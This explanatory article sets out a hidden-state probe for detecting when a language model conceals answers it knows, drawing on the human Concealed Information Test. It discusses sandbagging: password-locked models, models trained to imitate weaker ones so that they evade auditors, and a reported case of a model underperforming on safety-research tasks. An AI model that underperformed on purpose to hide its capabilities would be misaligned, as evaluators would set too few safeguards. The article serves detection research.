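# Probe of Internal Recognition: finding answers a language model knows but does not give

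## Why can't a wrong answer show whether a model knows the right one?

The Probe of Internal Recognition (PIR) tests whether a language model knows the answer to a question it has just answered wrongly. Hiskias Dingeto of StackOne Technologies introduced it in September 2026, in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*. The idea comes from the Concealed Information Test, which infers what a person knows by checking whether their body reacts more strongly to a true detail than to decoys. PIR shows a model a question with several candidate answers, then uses the numbers the model computes before its output to identify which candidate it treats as correct.

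Suppose, as a harmless example, that two language models are asked whether the capital of Australia is Sydney, Canberra, Melbourne or Perth, and both answer "Sydney". The correct answer is Canberra, and Sydney is the usual mistake.

The developers of one model, the locked model, trained it to get geography questions wrong unless the prompt contains a password. With the password, it outputs "Canberra". The other, the untaught model, learned from text that mentions Sydney constantly but almost never mentions where the Australian government sits. No password makes it output "Canberra", because it never learned that answer.

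Someone who sees only the outputs can't tell the two cases apart, because the word is the same in both. Dingeto says a model knows an answer if it gives that answer when nothing pushes it to conceal it, and conceals the answer if it knows it but outputs something else. Neither definition requires an intention, and the locked model may only be following a rule it learned in training.

Asking more questions helps a little. Blind guessing on a four-option test scores 0.25 on average. A locked model that avoided the right option every time would score close to zero, which would expose it, because a model has to track the right answers somehow to miss all of them. But a model can also underperform in subtler ways. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team train models to underperform and a second team try to pick them out from a group that included harmless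 models. The underperformers were harder to catch when the first team had trained them to imitate the outputs of a real, weaker model. Training them to copy the weaker model's probabilities for each possible next word, and not just its answers, also made them harder to catch. The second team could not reliably tell the underperformers from the harmless models.

### Where the difference matters

This ambiguity is much more serious when the question is about growing a pathogen than when it is about Canberra. Developers and governments test models for dangerous capabilities, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists what such tests need to cover: cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge, along with manipulation, deception, AI research and unconstrained autonomy. Many developers base their safeguards on the results. A low score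 is therefore treated as reassuring, but it is evidence that the model lacks a capability only if the model was trying.

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model that sandbags could go into use with fewer safeguards than it needs, and nobody outside would know. They say a capable model might avoid showing what it can do, a malicious developer might train a model to fail the tests, or sloppy training might produce the same behaviour by accident. Kumari reported in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic said its own models could temporarily lower their performance on dangerous-capability tests, either on human instruction or by their own choice.

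If a model answers a long list of hard virology questions correctly, it has shown that it can, guessing aside. Wrong answers are much weaker evidence that it can't, because the model may know the right answers and not give them. Its score is therefore only a lower bound on its ability, and a safety decision requires an upper bound.

OpenAI described the same difficulty in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the flagship model it released that September. OpenAI wrote that, with access only to a model's actions, it would be difficult to tell conclusively whether the model performed poorly on purpose or because it lacked the capability.

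A real case followed within weeks. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI report on a coding evaluation with matched tasks. Astra completed about 10 percent of the hidden grading items when the evaluators framed a task as safety research, and about 16 percent when they framed it as capabilities work. Most of the gap remained after OpenAI excluded runs in which Astra openly refused or wrote that it had decided to withhold help. Marcus Williams said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He offered a simpler explanation, that the model treats such tasks as dubious but also avoids refusing them openly. The cause is unsettled even though OpenAI had a second framing in which the same model did better. Someone testing for knowledge of pathogens may have no such comparison.

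The same problem arises with unlearning, which is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a model, such as private data or hazardous biology. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), defines the goal as making the model's outputs as close as possible to those of a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted data. If a developer tries to remove the fact about Canberra and the model then outputs "Sydney", the wrong answer is what the developer was hoping for.

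Ren and colleagues distinguish methods that aim to remove knowledge from methods that aim only to suppress it, so that the model may still encode the fact but behaves as if it had forgotten. Either kind can produce "Sydney", so that answer doesn't show whether the model still encodes the right one. Which kind is good enough depends on the purpose. Data-protection law may require removal, while suppression may be enough for a filter on harmful knowledge. Their survey also reviews findings that many methods designed for removal behave like suppression in practice.

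A direct question can miss knowledge that a model retains after unlearning. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) reports that unlearned facts can often still be recovered through a chain of related facts. A model might stop naming Canberra as Australia's capital but still place Parliament House in Canberra and describe it as the seat of the national government. Someone could then infer the capital by combining those two facts.

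The cases can also overlap. Taylor and colleagues list shallow unlearning as one way a model could end up sandbagging by accident. The developer believes the knowledge is gone, and the test results support that belief, but the model still has it.

### What a model computes before it answers

The computation that leads to a model's outputs might reveal a difference between the locked model and the untaught one even if the outputs don't. A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers, usually dozens. After each layer, the model holds a list of numbers for each token, often thousands long, called the token's hidden state. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens, so partway up the stack the hidden state at the end of "Canberra" can reflect the question as well as the city's name. The model converts hidden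 states into probabilities for the next token only after the last layer, and it uses those probabilities to produce an answer.

A list of numbers is a vector, and a vector marks a point in space. With two numbers the space is a flat map. With thousands it is impossible to picture, but the arithmetic stays the same. A direction in that space is like north-east on the map: some points lie further along it than others. To find out how far, multiply each number in the hidden state by the matching number in the direction and add up the results. This sum is the dot product, and it serves as a score. (Strictly, it is the distance along the direction times the direction's own length. That scales every score equally and leaves the ranking alone.)

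Here is the calculation with invented two-number hidden states and the direction (1, 2):

| Option | Hidden state | Dot product |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney | (3, 0) | 3×1 + 0×2 = 3 |
| Canberra | (1, 3) | 1×1 + 3×2 = 7 |
| Melbourne | (2, 1) | 2×1 + 1×2 = 4 |
| Perth | (0, 1) | 0×1 + 1×2 = 2 |

Canberra scores highest along this direction. Sydney has the larger first number, but that number might represent something else, such as how often the city appears in text. A hidden state encodes many properties, and which of them the score measures depends on the direction chosen.

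A probe is a simple calculation or classifier that reads one property out of hidden states. A linear probe does this with a weighted sum like the one above, and researchers usually find the weights by fitting them to examples. In *Inside-Out*, for example, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) fitted a linear probe to the hidden states of correct and incorrect question-and-answer pairs to predict which were correct. Earlier work that Dingeto builds on found that simple probes can often recover whether a statement is true even when the model's output is false. But high accuracy alone does not show what a probe has found, because the probe may rely on something that merely correlates with being correct, such as the length of an option.

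Accuracy is easy to interpret for a probe that picks one of four options, because guessing gives 0.25 and a perfect probe gets 1. Some detectors instead score each wrong answer for how likely it is to be concealment. These are usually measured by the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one.

Suppose a detector gives two concealed answers scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two ignorant answers scores of 0.6 and 0.1. The concealed answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of one concealed and one ignorant answer (all except 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, unlike accuracy on four-option questions, where 0.5 is twice chance.

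### Producing an answer and picking it out

A wrong answer can also come from failing to retrieve something one knows, as when a word is on the tip of the tongue. Memory researchers distinguish recall, which is producing an answer, from recognition, which is picking it out when shown. In the statistical account in *Graceful forgetting* (2025), recognition evaluates memory at a given item, whereas recall has to draw an item from memory. *Key-value memory in the brain* (2025) describes the standard experiment, in which researchers ask people hard general-knowledge questions, have them rate how strongly they feel they know the answers they can't produce, and then test whether they recognise those answers among alternatives.

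Language models can also store a fact and fail to recall it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the source text up to the answer and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question placed there. To check recall, they asked about the fact without the source text, in different phrasings and in both directions. The strongest models had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts but failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third when they answered without reasoning first.

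Whether a model answered correctly depended largely on the direction of the question. A model may be able to say where the band Oasis played its first gig but not which famous band first played at the Boardwalk club. Calderon and colleagues found that nearly all the models did worse on such reversed questions when they had to produce the answer. When the models could choose the answer from a list that included three distractors (plausible wrong answers), the disadvantage disappeared, and nine of the 13 models did better on the reversed form.

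Asking repeatedly doesn't always draw out a stored answer either. Gekhman and colleagues tested three small open models, none of them trained to conceal anything, on about 1,700 questions about facts such as a person's spouse or a book's author. They drew 1,000 answers per question. For 9 percent of the questions, their probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 tries.

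The Australian question lists "Canberra" among its options, so a model that is trying to answer correctly only has to recognise it. But the model's choice of option is still an output, and the locked model's training changed its outputs. PIR also tests recognition, but it reads the hidden states of the four options instead of the model's choice. Testing recognition shows less than testing ability would, because a model that can pick the right step of a laboratory procedure out of four may be unable to write the procedure down.

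Dingeto's central claim is that the correct option still stands out from its distractors in the hidden states when a model conceals an answer it knows, but not when the model never learned the answer or unlearning has erased it. If this is right, PIR can tell the locked model's "Sydney" from the untaught model's.

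## How does the Concealed Information Test work on people?

The psychologist David Lykken introduced the Concealed Information Test (CIT) in 1959 as the Guilty Knowledge Test. The test is multiple-choice, but the suspect's spoken answers don't count. Japan is the only country where police use it widely. *Broadening the Use of the Concealed Information Test in the Field* (Matsuda, Ogawa and Tsuneoka, 2019) reports that about 100 examiners there handle about 5,000 cases a year.

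Suppose a bank robber escaped by car. *It's a match!?* (Geven, Ben-Shakhar and colleagues, 2019) gives a question that an examiner might draft: did the perpetrator flee by train, bike, taxi, car or bus? The robber knows the answer. The test works only if someone uninvolved in the robbery can't tell the true item from the four decoys.

In Japan, the examiner first asks what the suspect knows about the crime and drops any question the suspect admits they can answer. Next the examiner attaches sensors for sweating, breathing, heart rate and pulse. Before each question, the suspect sees the options and can say whether one of them matters to them for a reason unrelated to the crime. Matsuda and colleagues give the example of a man who bought a watch a few days earlier and may react to "watch" in a question about stolen goods. Then the examiner reads out the options 20 to 30 seconds apart. The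 examiner usually goes through the list three to five times, changing the order, and checks whether the reactions to one item differ from the reactions to the others.

Sweating makes the skin conduct electricity better, so skin conductance is a common measure. Here are invented readings for two suspects:

| Option | Frightened innocent suspect | Calm guilty suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Train | 0.9 | 0.2 |
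| Bike | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Taxi | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Car (true) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Bus | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The innocent suspect reacts strongly to everything, and "car" scores 0.9, the same as the average for the decoys. The guilty suspect's largest reaction is smaller than any of the innocent suspect's, but it is 0.3 above that suspect's own average for the decoys. Because the examiner compares each suspect's reactions only with each other, general nervousness cancels out.

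The ordinary polygraph interview guards much less well than the CIT against mistaking nerves for guilt. In its most common form, the comparison question test, the examiner tries to catch a lie by asking directly whether the suspect committed the crime and comparing the reaction with the reaction to a broader question, such as whether the suspect has ever taken something that belonged to someone else. Ben-Shakhar (2012), in *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*, objects that no bodily response is specific to lying, and that an honest suspect may also react strongly to an accusation. The CIT, which inspired PIR, tests only whether the suspect recognises a detail. Investigators have to infer any lie from other evidence, although Dingeto's title uses the phrase "lie detector test".

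### Why the true item stands out

The main explanation is the orienting response, an automatic reaction to something new or significant. The skin sweats more, the heart slows, breathing becomes shallower and the pupils widen. The word "car" is ordinary to most people but significant to someone who has just driven away from a robbery.

Ben-Shakhar reviews the evidence for this account. Reactions in the CIT show the same bodily pattern as orienting responses, also fade with repetition, and get stronger when the true item comes up less often. However, the heart can stay slow for 15 seconds, whereas an orienting response should slow it for only about five. The effort of holding back a response may also contribute to the reactions, in which case the examiner is measuring both recognition and hiding.

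### What an innocent suspect risks

If the decoys are good, an uninformed suspect is equally likely to react most strongly to any of the five options, so the true item draws the strongest reaction on a given question with probability 1/5. With six independent questions, it does so every time with probability (1/5)^6, or about 1 in 15,600. The examiner can therefore set the risk to innocent people in advance by choosing the number of questions and options.

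Such a strict rule would clear most guilty people too. Suppose a guilty suspect missed or forgot some details and reacts most strongly to the true item on 80 percent of questions. The chance of doing so on all six is 0.8^6, or only 26 percent. If the examiner requires four out of six instead, the test catches 90 percent of such suspects, while the risk to an innocent one rises to 1.7 percent:

15 × 0.2^4 × 0.8^2 + 6 × 0.2^5 × 0.8 + 0.2^6 ≈ 0.017

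More questions improve both figures. With twelve questions and a threshold of seven, the test would catch 98 percent of guilty suspects and wrongly flag 0.4 percent of innocent ones.

But these have to be different questions. Matsuda and colleagues cite a finding that twelve questions asked once each separated guilty from innocent people much better than one question asked twelve times. The options also have to be equally plausible. The getaway question may not meet this requirement, because many people would guess that a bank robber left by car. When Japanese courts discuss CIT results, they consider whether the defendant might have guessed.

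### How well it works in the laboratory

In his first experiment, Lykken had 49 male students act out a mock murder, a mock theft, both or neither. He then measured their skin conductance during six questions about each crime. When a student was questioned about a crime he had acted out, the test identified him as guilty in 44 of 50 interrogations (88 percent). It misclassified none of the innocent. Many students had been at the scene for only a few minutes and said afterwards that they hadn't noticed some of the details.

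Later researchers also measured the P300, a positive swing in the brain's electrical activity that electrodes on the scalp pick up roughly 300 to 800 milliseconds after a person perceives something rare and meaningful. For a guilty person, the true item is rare because the decoys outnumber it, and meaningful because it comes from the crime. An uninformed person has no reason to respond to it differently from a decoy.

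In *The Truth Will Out*, Farwell and Donchin (1991) had 20 people take part in one of two mock espionage scenarios and tested each of them on both, so every participant was informed on one test and uninformed on the other. Participants read short phrases on a screen. About a sixth came from the scenario being tested, another sixth were targets, and the rest were decoys. The targets were unrelated to the scenario, and participants had to press a different switch when they saw one. This kept their attention and showed what each person's P300 looked like. The researchers then used a computer to resample the recordings many times and test whether the responses to the scenario phrases were more like those to the targets or those to the decoys.

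The analysis reached no verdict in 12.5 percent of cases and was right in all the others. *Concealed information detection, brain fingerprinting and the P300* breaks these results down into 18 correct guilty verdicts out of 20, 17 correct innocent verdicts out of 20, and five indeterminate cases. *P300 in detecting concealed information and deception* (Rosenfeld, 2019) points out that the participants had rehearsed the details to perfection before the test. A real culprit might remember the crime much less well.

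Individual experiments like these are small, so researchers pool them in meta-analyses. The usual effect size is the difference between two average scores divided by their typical spread (the standard deviation). In a 2014 meta-analysis, Meijer and colleagues found effect sizes of 1.89 for the P300, 1.55 for skin conductance, 1.11 for breathing and 0.89 for heart rate. Ben-Shakhar noted that 80 percent of the P300 studies in an earlier version of that analysis came from Rosenfeld's laboratory.

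In 2025, Knappe, Ullsperger and Kirschner, in *Decoding deception with the P300*, pooled 54 P300 studies, counting separate experimental conditions, and found a lower average of 1.59. This means that the average knowledgeable person scored 1.59 standard deviations above the average person without the knowledge. Knappe and colleagues also give a formula for converting the effect size d into an AUC:

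AUC = Φ(d/√2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. An effect size of 1.59 gives an AUC of about 0.87. Even with an effect this large, a cut-off halfway between the two groups' averages misclassifies about 21 percent of each group, if both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width.

Results also varied widely between studies. Knappe and colleagues estimated that the effect in a new study could plausibly fall between 0.31 and 2.87, or an AUC between 0.59 and 0.98. The average effect was 1.95 when the true items were personal facts such as the participant's own name, but only 1.11 for mock crimes, which are closer to police work. Part of that gap may come from other differences between the studies. Many of the experiments tested no innocent people and instead compared the guilty participants with simulated innocent ones.

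In one experiment in their analysis, the effect was 1.74 when participants lied about recognising the true item and 1.11 when they told the truth. Recognition alone produced a clear response, and lying seems to have added to it.

### What happens with real suspects

Ben-Shakhar found only two published studies of the CIT's accuracy in real criminal cases, both from the Israeli police. The false-positive rates were low, at 2 and 5 percent, but the false-negative rates were 42 and 20 percent, so the police missed many people who had the knowledge. Ben-Shakhar attributes these misses partly to how the police used the test. They asked each suspect only two or so questions, straight after an ordinary polygraph interview, when the suspect's reactions may already have faded.

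The better of the two field results is not far from laboratory performance. Matsuda and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis of laboratory studies with average rates of 4.1 percent for false positives and 19.4 percent for false negatives. But two field studies are very little evidence, and Orthey, Tsuyama and colleagues (2026) note in *The effect of age-related decline in physiological activity* that almost all the laboratory evidence comes from young, healthy university students.

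A missing reaction is weak evidence of ignorance, because a culprit may not have noticed the detail or may have forgotten it. Ben-Shakhar reports that after one or two weeks people mostly forget peripheral details, such as a picture on the wall, while central ones, such as the weapon, can still produce strong reactions. This makes a good test harder to write, because central details are also the most likely to appear in the news.

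The test can show that someone recognises a detail of a crime, but not how they learned it, so a positive result is weaker evidence of guilt if the details have leaked. Geven and colleagues describe an experiment in which some participants "murdered" and robbed a medical mannequin, while others were innocent but had heard the details. The informed innocent participants also reacted to the true items.

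Researchers have tried asking about actions ("How did you flee?") so that innocent people who know details of the crime can truthfully deny everything. In one comparison this lowered the false-positive rate among such people, but only to 50 percent, and a later study found no benefit. Japanese examiners often ask about something more specific, such as the make of the getaway car. The public may not know the make, but the robber may not remember it either. Geven and colleagues had participants plan a mock robbery, then timed their responses to the options. Detection worked better when the question matched what participants had learned. For example, "Citroën" was a better test item for those who had learned "Citroën" than for those who had learned only "car".

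Suspects can also weaken the test with deliberate countermeasures, although some versions resist these better than others.

### What carries over to a language model

Like the CIT, PIR compares a correct option with distractors from the same question, so anything that affects all the options equally cancels out, as the frightened suspect's nerves did. Also as in the CIT, a positive result can indicate recognition without explaining the answer given. For example, it can indicate that a model recognises "Canberra", but not why it answered "Sydney".

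The human test closest to PIR is the searching CIT, in which the examiner doesn't know the true item. In a missing-person case, Japanese police might name several cities and search the one that draws a different reaction. PIR also picks an option for each question without using that question's correct answer. Finding an unknown detail is harder than checking a known one. In an experiment Ben-Shakhar describes, researchers detected 10 of the 12 people who had planned a mock terrorist attack, with no false positives, but identified only 21 of the 36 details the planners were hiding.

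Sweating and the P300 are involuntary reactions to whatever is significant to a person, and the examiner knows beforehand which kind of reaction to look for. Dingeto had no such known reaction to measure in a language model, so PIR starts from questions the model answers correctly in the honest condition, when nothing pushes it to hide what it knows, and finds a direction that separates the correct options from their distractors.

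Japanese examiners do something slightly similar before the real questions. They have the suspect choose a playing card and watch the suspect's reaction to its number. But this only shows them how a familiar kind of reaction looks in that suspect, whereas PIR has to learn from examples what its signal is.

Fitting the direction to correct answers matters because the most striking option may be wrong. If the question is Australia's capital, a measure of familiarity could easily score Sydney higher than Canberra because Sydney is more famous. A direction fitted to correct answers should score Canberra higher if the model knows the capital and the fit has captured correctness itself. The signal is also not involuntary in the way a human response is, since further training can change the hidden states that PIR measures.

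Keeping the details secret matters less when testing a model. A leak ruins the human test because investigators want to know whether the suspect was at the crime, and someone who read about the weapon in a newspaper can recognise it without having been there. An evaluator only wants to know whether the model has the knowledge, so its source doesn't matter. The comparable problem is that a model can guess the correct answer from the wording of the options. Dingeto could do this 30 percent of the time in one experiment, against 25 percent by chance. The calculation that protects an innocent suspect therefore doesn't carry over directly, and Dingeto measures how often PIR picks the correct option on questions the model doesn't know.

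## How does the probe find the answer a model recognises?

PIR uses only averages to find the direction that separates correct options from their distractors. It then scores a new question's options along that direction using only dot products.

An evaluator first gives the model multiple-choice questions in the honest condition and keeps the ones it gets right, called the known questions. For each known question, the evaluator puts the question and all its options in the prompt and records the hidden state at the last token of every option, at one chosen layer. Dingeto calls this hidden state the option span. A question with four options yields four option spans, one for the correct option and three for the distractors. In Gemma-2-9B, the open Google model that Dingeto used for most of the tests, each option span is a list of 3,584 numbers.

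The evaluator then averages the distractors' spans and subtracts the result from the correct option's span. The mean of these differences over all n known questions is the recognition direction, w:

w = (1/n) × Σ (x_correct − mean of x_distractors)

Here x is an option span, and the sum runs over the known questions. For a new question, the evaluator records the option spans at the same layer and gives each option j a score:

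r_j = x_j · w

The option with the highest score is the recognised answer. The model's own answer does not affect this step, because the options come before it in the text.

*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) traces this method to Li and colleagues, who took the difference between the average hidden states of true and false sentences and used it to make models more truthful. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) turned the same difference into a probe. If every question has the same number of options, PIR's formula also reduces to the mean of all correct options minus the mean of all distractors. PIR adds the step of pairing every correct option with distractors from its own question, so the two groups can't differ in subject matter, as a loose collection of true and false sentences might.

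### An example with two numbers

Suppose a model's hidden states had only two numbers, and the evaluator had found two known questions. All the values here are invented.

| Known question | Correct option | Distractors | Mean distractor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (4, 1) | (2, 1), (1, 2), (3, 0) | (2, 1) | (2, 0) |
| Second | (3, 3) | (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 2) | (2, 2) | (1, 1) |

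The average of (2, 0) and (1, 1) is (1.5, 0.5), so that is w. The evaluator can now score a new question:

| Option | Option span | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | 1×1.5 + 2×0.5 = 2.5 |
| B | (3, 1) | 3×1.5 + 1×0.5 = 5.0 |
| C | (1, 0) | 1×1.5 + 0×0.5 = 1.5 |
| D | (2, 1) | 2×1.5 + 1×0.5 = 3.5 |

B is the recognised answer, whatever the model goes on to output.

If something about the question added (10, 10) to all four spans, every score would rise by 20 and B would still come first. A suspect's general nervousness cancels out in the same way in the human test. The effect of an option's place in the list does not cancel, because each option has a different place. A language model processes text from left to right, so the hidden state at the end of option A can't reflect options B, C and D, while the one at the end of D can reflect all four. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong,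 Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) reports that, in two small models, hidden states at the option letters cluster by position, with the first option set apart from the rest. If the correct answer were usually the third option, w would partly measure whether an option is third. Dingeto therefore counterbalances the questions so that each position is equally likely to hold the correct answer.

### Which token and which layer

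The last token of an option is a natural place to read, because only there has the model processed the whole option. Dingeto compared three ways of reading an option on Gemma-2-9B after instructing the model to answer against what it knew. Recognition accuracy was 0.85 at the last token, 0.79 with an average over all the option's tokens, and 0.53 at the first token. The baseline, measured on questions the model doesn't know, was between 0.25 and 0.32. Even first-token accuracy was above this baseline, perhaps because many options are short or easy to identify from their first word.

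Independent work supports applying the probe at the end of each option. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on the line break after each option in a set of school science questions, scored all four options and chose the highest, much as PIR does. They then applied the same probe, without refitting it, to a simple task in which the model only had to find a colour named in the question. The probe picked the correct option every time across the middle and late layers of both models.

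Dingeto chooses the layer by cross-validation. The evaluator divides the known questions into groups, fits the direction w on all the groups but one, and measures accuracy on the group left out, so w is never tested on a question used to fit it. The layer's score is the average accuracy after each group has been left out once. The evaluator repeats this for every layer and picks the one with the highest score.

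Taking the best layer's score still overstates the result slightly, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck. Suppose a model knew nothing and the evaluator tried 43 layers on 100 four-option questions. Each layer would score 0.25 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.04. If the layers were independent, the best of them would score about 0.34. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real effect is smaller, but it could still make a model that knows nothing appear to recognise the answers weakly.

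The remedy is to choose the layer without using the questions that measure the final accuracy. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) does this for probes that detect harmful requests. It splits the data into eight groups and chooses the layer for each test group using only the other seven. Dingeto reanalyses the main results with a similar nested procedure, which lowers the measured recognition accuracy for one model that had undergone unlearning from 0.39 to 0.30.

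In Gemma-2-9B, the signal is absent from the early layers, peaks at layer 24 of 43 and fades towards the unknown-item baseline near the output. (Google DeepMind's *Gemma 2* (2024) lists 42 layers for this model, so Dingeto probably also counts the input to the first layer.) Other researchers also found the middle layers most informative. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, used the same model and could best predict whether it would output "True" or "False" from about layer 21. Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, traced a model's choice of answer letter to a few middle layers.

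The fade near the output is less general. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, saw only a slight decline in late layers when they trained probes to detect deceptive responses. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports no late collapse in four Gemma 3 models. Wong and colleagues' probe, the closest of these to PIR, also stayed accurate in late layers.

One possible explanation is that the last layers prepare the next token. After "Canberra" in a list of options, the next token is only a line break or another letter, so whether Canberra is correct may no longer be a prominent feature of the hidden state. A probe with fitted weights can still pick up a faint feature by discounting the prominent ones, but a plain difference of averages can't. Wong and colleagues' results fit this account. When they looked only at the directions along which hidden states varied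 most, they saw correctness mainly in the middle layers, but their fitted probe could still read it in the last layers. It may also matter that their models were answering honestly, while Dingeto's was instructed to deceive. Dingeto's curve shows where PIR can read the recognised answer, but the model may still encode that answer in layers where PIR fails.

### How many known questions it takes

With the best layer already chosen, Dingeto fitted the direction w on only ten known questions and reached a recognition accuracy of 0.82. Accuracy stayed between 0.80 and 0.83 with up to 160 questions. But using only ten questions to choose among the 43 layers as well would be much less reliable.

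For comparison, Gekhman and colleagues used 2,000 questions to train a probe that finds answers a model never produced, although 1,000 gave nearly the same performance. They used logistic regression, which adjusts a separate weight for every number in the hidden state. PIR takes an average instead of adjusting weights, and that average stabilises after a few examples if the correct options all differ from their distractors in roughly the same way.

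In *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), a method very close to PIR's, which takes a mean direction from fifty examples, came within 2.1 percentage points of a logistic regression trained on the same fifty. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes to detect spam and dishonesty from one to ten positive examples. The probes generally did better with many negative examples than with equal numbers of positives and negatives. PIR already has more negatives than positives, because each four-option question supplies three distractors for every correct option.

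### When a few numbers are enormous

A plain average has a weakness on some models. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that a few numbers in a model's hidden states can be up to 100,000 times larger than the others. These massive activations occur in the same few places in the list each time. A dot product adds up all its terms, so one huge number can outweigh thousands of informative ones.

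Suppose the hidden states in the example above had a third number that was always near 5,000 and had nothing to do with the answer. With only two known questions, the average difference in that number could easily be 10 by chance, making w equal to (1.5, 0.5, 10). If the third number were 5,010 for option A and 5,000 for option B, it would add 100 more to A's score than to B's, outweighing B's lead of 2.5 on the first two numbers.

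Dingeto's solution is to standardise the numbers. For each position in the list, the evaluator computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ over the option spans used for fitting, and replaces each number x with (x − μ)/σ. The evaluator then computes the recognition direction and the scores from the standardised numbers. Subtracting μ doesn't affect the ranking, because it shifts every option's score equally. Dividing by σ does affect it, and the division applies to both the option's number and the matching number in w. If the third number had a standard deviation of 100, standardising would shrink its contribution by a factor of 10,000, reducing A's advantage from 100 to 0.01. If the first two numbers had standard deviations near 1, B would lead again.

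Standardising raised recognition accuracy on Gemma 3 from 0.389 to 0.735, but it isn't needed on every model. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) offer a likely reason in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*. In most models, massive activations sit on the first token of the text, on punctuation or on words with little meaning, where PIR doesn't usually read. In two of the three Gemma 3 models studied, massive activations also appeared on ordinary words such as "polished" and "cold", and an option can easily end with such a word. In Gemma-2-9B, massive activations appeared only when the text began with a special start token, which suggests that they sit on that token.

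Standardising helps PIR because PIR never fits its weights and so has no other way to discount a large, useless number. Standardising adds no information, and *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) points out that it doesn't change whether a linear probe can separate two groups.

The Gemma 3 result also shows that a low score can be misleading. Without standardising, an evaluator would have got 0.389, which is within the 0.28 to 0.40 range of the unknown-item baseline across Dingeto's eight models, and might have wrongly concluded that the model didn't know the answers. An evaluator can guard against this by first checking that PIR works on questions the same model answers honestly.

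### Flagging a possible concealment

In a real test, the evaluator has an answer from the model and wants to know whether to be suspicious of it. The divergence detector subtracts the score of the answer given from the score of the recognised answer:

divergence score = (highest r_j) − (r of the answer given)

In the example, B scores 5.0. If the model outputs D, the divergence score is 5.0 − 3.5 = 1.5. If it outputs B, the divergence score is 0, the lowest possible value.

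The score should also be low when the model doesn't know the answer, because no option stands out. If the four options scored 2.1, 2.4, 2.0 and 2.3, the divergence score couldn't exceed 0.4 whichever one the model chose. So a low score isn't evidence that the model knows the subject. Doubling every number in w would double the divergence score, so the evaluator has to interpret a high score by comparing it with scores on questions the model doesn't know.

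Dingeto measures the detector's AUC for telling answers the model conceals from answers it does not know. A question counts as known only if an honest copy of the model answers it correctly in every rotation of the options. With four options there are four rotations, so blind guessing would have a 1 in 256 chance of passing them all, and a model that always chose option A would get exactly one right.

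The detector's direction, w, comes from an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before the training that may have taught it to conceal answers. Without the password, an evaluator can't tell from the locked model's answers which geography questions it knows, but the earlier checkpoint has not yet learned to hide its answers. The evaluator uses that copy to find the known questions, fits w to its hidden states, and then scores the later model's hidden states with w. Because the fit excludes the later model's hidden states, w can't pick up quirks of the concealment itself.

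The method assumes that further training leaves the direction roughly unchanged. Tsatsos tested a similar assumption with probes for harmful requests. He fitted each probe on one of four base models and applied it unchanged to two successors, one trained as a chat model and one trained on a stronger model's worked reasoning. The direction separating harmful from harmless prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC on the main set of prompts changed by no more than 0.027.

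Geometry explains why the old probes lose so little of the separation between the two groups after such a large rotation. If a direction turns by an angle θ and nothing else changes, the old direction still captures a share cos θ of the separation, which is 0.82 at 35 degrees. In the models trained on reasoning, the old probes kept between 0.88 and 0.98, slightly more than expected from the rotation alone.

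However, none of those successors had been trained to conceal anything, and the evidence from them concerns harmfulness rather than correctness. Dingeto's own tests provide more direct support. In one model trained to sandbag, a direction from the earlier checkpoint picked out 82 percent of the concealed answers. Training that targets the hidden states themselves could break the assumption.

The need for an earlier checkpoint also limits who can use the detector. A developer checking its own unlearning has one, and so does someone comparing a released open model with a copy they suspect was tampered with. An outside tester who can only send prompts to a finished product has neither the checkpoint nor the hidden states. The checkpoint must also predate the concealment, because if the model had already learned to hide certain answers, those questions would look unknown on the earlier copy too.

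### Questions without options

Many questions come without a list of possible answers, so Dingeto builds one from the model's own attempts. Suppose the question is "Who was Australia's first prime minister?" The evaluator asks it repeatedly, sometimes in the ordinary way and sometimes in a way meant to bring out the model's real ability, such as by including the locked model's password. The ordinary runs might give "Alfred Deakin" and "Robert Menzies", and the runs with the password might give the correct answer, "Edmund Barton". After merging trivial variants of the same name, the evaluator has three candidates.

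Each candidate then goes into its own short text that states the question and gives the candidate as the answer. The evaluator reads the hidden state at the candidate's last token and scores it against w as before. Because each candidate has a separate text, its place in a list can't affect its score.

Dingeto tested this with an honest model on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, using only questions for which the model had produced both a correct and a wrong candidate. PIR picked a correct candidate 71 percent of the time. Picking at random would have succeeded 42 percent of the time, which implies that the lists of candidates were usually short.

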